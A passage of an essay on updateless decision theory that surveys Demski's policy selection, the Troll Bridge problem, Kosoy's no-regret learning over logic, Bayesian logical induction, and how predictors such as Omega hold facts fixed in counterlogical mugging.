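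Suppose such an agent advances by one stage a day, can calculate the digit by stage 30, and uses f(n) = √n, rounded down. On day 30 the agent has calculated the digit, but stage 5 still determines its policy, so it pays whenever Omega asks. It stops on day 900, when stage 30 begins to determine its policy. If the digit had taken 60 stages to calculate, it would have stopped on day 3,600. The stopping date here depends on how hard the fact was to discover, which seems a slightly better basis for stopping than how long ago the agent observed it, but f is just as arbitrary as before.

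Demski acknowledged this from the beginning, calling policy selection "just a dirty trick" that gives no guidance about f. A commenter suggested letting stage f(f(n)) decide how to use stage f(n), but that still requires choosing f. Demski replied that he would prefer a method that follows people's sense of which facts an agent should set aside. An agent that updates too little may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate. He also worried that the early stage locks in its policy. An agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use while remaining consistent would be more satisfying.

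Another defect appears in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross deliberately, but Demski's proof sketch suggests that it eventually won't.

The sketch relies on Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "if I cross, I get 0". If the agent had proved S, it would prefer to stay put and would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So S would be true if it were provable. The agent can therefore prove S by Löb's theorem, and from then on it crosses only at random. A slower f only delays this. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and a commenter doubted that it worked. If it does work, more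 calculation makes this agent behave worse, even though no other branch is involved.

His doubts had grown by June 2019, when he published *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. He argued that thinking for longer is itself a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. An early stage can choose well only if its beliefs reflect how poor they are, and logical induction doesn't guarantee this.

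Demski also saw a difficulty when two UDT agents meet, because they enter a commitment race in which both decide while knowing as little as possible. He argued that agents generally have to learn what to expect from each other to coordinate, even if only by calculating how similar games would go. He concluded that being updateless still seemed wise for empirical facts but didn't seem to make sense for logical ones. Yet he found it "quite uncomfortable" to treat the two so differently, and suspected that they can't be cleanly divided.

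### Keeping the prior for physics and learning about logic

Kosoy accepts the division. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* more than a year after it appeared, she agrees with Demski that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She proposes that an agent should keep its prior for physics and learn about logic. It should learn about logic as a frequentist, with guarantees of doing well whichever mathematical hypothesis is true.

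She divides things this way because traps make it impossible to guarantee that an agent will learn every physical fact it needs. But the agent can safely calculate what would happen if a dangerous button worked in a certain way, as long as the calculation has no side effects. With enough computing power, it can run as many of these calculations as it likes. The more mathematics it learns, the more accurately it can work out which policy is best under its physical prior.

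Kosoy's formal version of this idea belongs to a theory that Kosoy and Appel introduced in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and that Kosoy has renamed Formal Computational Realism. The theory's hypotheses describe physical states and the results of computations together, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of imprecise probabilities, which let an agent consider a set of probability distributions instead of committing to one.

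Her definition of learning divides the agent into a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller. During training, the Learner uses the Simulator to run computations and studies the results, without observing the outside world. It then writes a program for the Controller, which interacts with the world after training. Training can take any amount of computing time.

*Regret* is the additional loss the agent should expect from its own choices compared with the best alternative. The *no-regret criterion* requires that, for each mathematical hypothesis Θ in some chosen class,

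regret after computing time N ≤ ε(Θ, N), where ε(Θ, N) → 0 as N → ∞.

The class and how fast ε shrinks determine how demanding this is. Hypotheses may take longer to learn if they are more complicated or if the agent can test them only by very long computations. The criterion doesn't require the agent to learn anything about computations that never finish.

In the endless counterlogical mugging, an agent that kept paying on a digit it had already calculated would lose $100 each time compared with refusing. Its regret would never shrink, so the criterion rules out this behavior. If Omega used a new and harder digit every time, refusing would cost the agent an average of $4,950 each time, so it should learn to pay. Kosoy says that her agents would behave this way, given an appropriate definition of "new", and that this arguably resolves the tension Demski described. She also believes that the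 criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, but left for future work both the proof and the exact conditions under which such an agent would match UDT.

Even if the proof succeeds, it may not cover the cases Demski began with. He used a coin toss, which is a fact of physics, before he used π. An agent that keeps its physical prior will keep paying on a single coin forever. It will also keep giving Lizard World its original weight, however much evidence it gathers on Earth. If the learning Kosoy expects concerns only calculations, both problems remain.

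Calculation could reduce the lizards' influence. Whether a given set of simple physical laws would produce lizards who reward updatefulness is a mathematical question, and an agent might have overestimated how many sets of laws would. But the agent would still have to obey any lizards that the calculation did not rule out, if they promised a large enough reward.

### Treating a calculation as an observation

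Demski and colleagues instead look for a single principle that covers both kinds of fact. They would like an agent to be updateless in principle about its calculations but to act as if it had updated whenever this is advantageous. In their game with demonstration flips, the agent already does this for a coin, since it learns from the flips when Omega's prediction takes them as given. If the same held for calculations, poor early beliefs would do much less damage.

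The first obstacle is defining what the agent observes when it calculates. Its beliefs change without new sensory input, and a list of proved theorems doesn't capture everything it has worked out. The agent's complete set of beliefs is therefore treated as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every state of belief the agent might reach.

This brings back the problem of fitting later beliefs inside earlier ones. At any stage, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many statements. A statement listing all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any of these, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for it, and UDT can't weigh the possible observations.

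Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* fills this gap. It keeps the inductor's prices for the short statements, apart from some rounding, and adds suitable probabilities for the long ones. These have to satisfy

P_today(φ) = Σ_Q P_today(tomorrow's prices are Q) × Q(φ),

where φ is any statement and Q is a possible list of prices. For example, if the agent expects tomorrow's price for "the digit is 1" to be either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, today's price must be 0.5. Learning tomorrow's prices then counts as ordinary Bayesian updating on an observation, even though the agent has only been calculating.

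The condition is still too weak. An agent can satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change would then have probability zero, so the agent's policy for responding to one would not affect its expected utility. Demski and colleagues call this solution unsatisfying and conclude that the construction needs further conditions. They suggest requiring expected values to add up properly, and they adopt Soto's proposal for passing knowledge from short statements to long ones, under which an agent that believes something of every number should believe it of each particular number, however long that number takes to write down.

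They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let an agent use UDT 1.0 with its uncertainty about calculations and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. Soto and Demski tried something similar in *Logically updateless decision-making* (2023). According to Demski and colleagues, that work specified a version of UDT, but not a very good one, and it didn't yield a tiling theorem.

### What the predictor holds fixed

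*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post based largely on a discussion with Demski, asks what Omega is predicting when it uses a digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if it were 1 to decide whether to hand over the $10,000. If Omega used a coin instead, it could imagine the other outcome while leaving everything before the toss unchanged. But a digit of π can be calculated in countless ways. Changing the result of one calculation while leaving the others alone creates a contradiction, and to remove every contradiction Omega would have to change all of mathematics.

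Omega could instead alter the most obvious calculations of π in its model of the agent. The result then depends on how the agent calculates. If one agent's calculations are so well disguised that Omega misses them, the agent in Omega's model is still confident that the digit is 0. When Omega asks it for $100, it realises that it is in a hypothetical situation and pays, since it has nothing real to lose. A second agent calculates openly, so Omega's change convinces it that the digit is 1, and it refuses. The first agent gets $10,000 and the second gets nothing, although the two would behave identically in the real world. *Doubts about Updatelessness* therefore calls the problem unfair.

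This is a serious objection to paying on π, because if it is right, there is no definite fact about what the agent would have done. It applies less to problems such as Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor makes an ordinary prediction about the real world and doesn't have to imagine false mathematics. But an agent that acts on every calculation it can finish still loses $999,000 in that problem. Kosoy suspects that her agents would eventually do well against predictors whose behaviour changes only gradually as the agent's probabilities change, but she hasn't proved this either.

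The post also notes that more information can't hurt if Omega holds that information fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. Suppose Omega generates two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it three quarters of the time. If the second bit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Now suppose the agent can look at the first bit before choosing its policy, and Omega holds that bit fixed. If the first bit is 1, paying is worth ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Looking first is therefore worth $0.625 on average, which is better than always paying.

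If Omega does vary the first bit, the agent may do better to choose its policy before looking. As with the demonstration flips, the rule is to learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case and only then choose a policy for the rest. The post's proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical induction, but the rule is the same for logical and empirical facts.

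| | Omega holds the fact fixed | Omega considers what the agent would do if the fact were different |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical fact | Earlier flips that reveal a coin's bias: use them | The official toss: ignore it |
| Mathematical fact | A long sum that determines a coin's bias: use it | A digit of π: ignore it, if Omega's question has an answer |

The entry for the long sum assumes that the result shows whether Omega's coin is fair or lands tails 999 times in 1,000. If the coin is fair, paying is worth $4,950. If it is biased, paying is worth −$99.90 + $10, or −$89.90. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after finishing the sum, the agent should finish it and act on the result, just as it should learn from the flips.

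Judging from the table, the distinction between logic and physics is only a rule of thumb for the difference that matters. The rule is reasonable because early mathematical beliefs are especially bad and predictors will often have no sensible way to vary a mathematical fact. But an agent that followed it strictly would sometimes ignore evidence it could safely use, and sometimes use a calculation it would do better to ignore.

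Where the line falls between logical and empirical facts also depends on the prior. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with a program that turns a secret number into heads or tails. If the agent's prior already specifies the number, the result is a fact of mathematics, and an agent that learns about logic will stop paying once it has run the program. If the agent has to discover the number by looking, the result depends on an empirical fact, and an agent that keeps its physical prior will pay forever. Kosoy could reply that this is correct, since only the second agent's prior contains a consistent world in which Omega hands over the money. But by the same reasoning, if the universe is deterministic and the agent's prior specifies its laws and starting conditions exactly, every coin toss is a matter of calculation, and the agent will never pay Omega for a toss whose result it has worked out.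 With a broad prior, calculation alone settles almost nothing, so the lizards continue to influence what the agent does.
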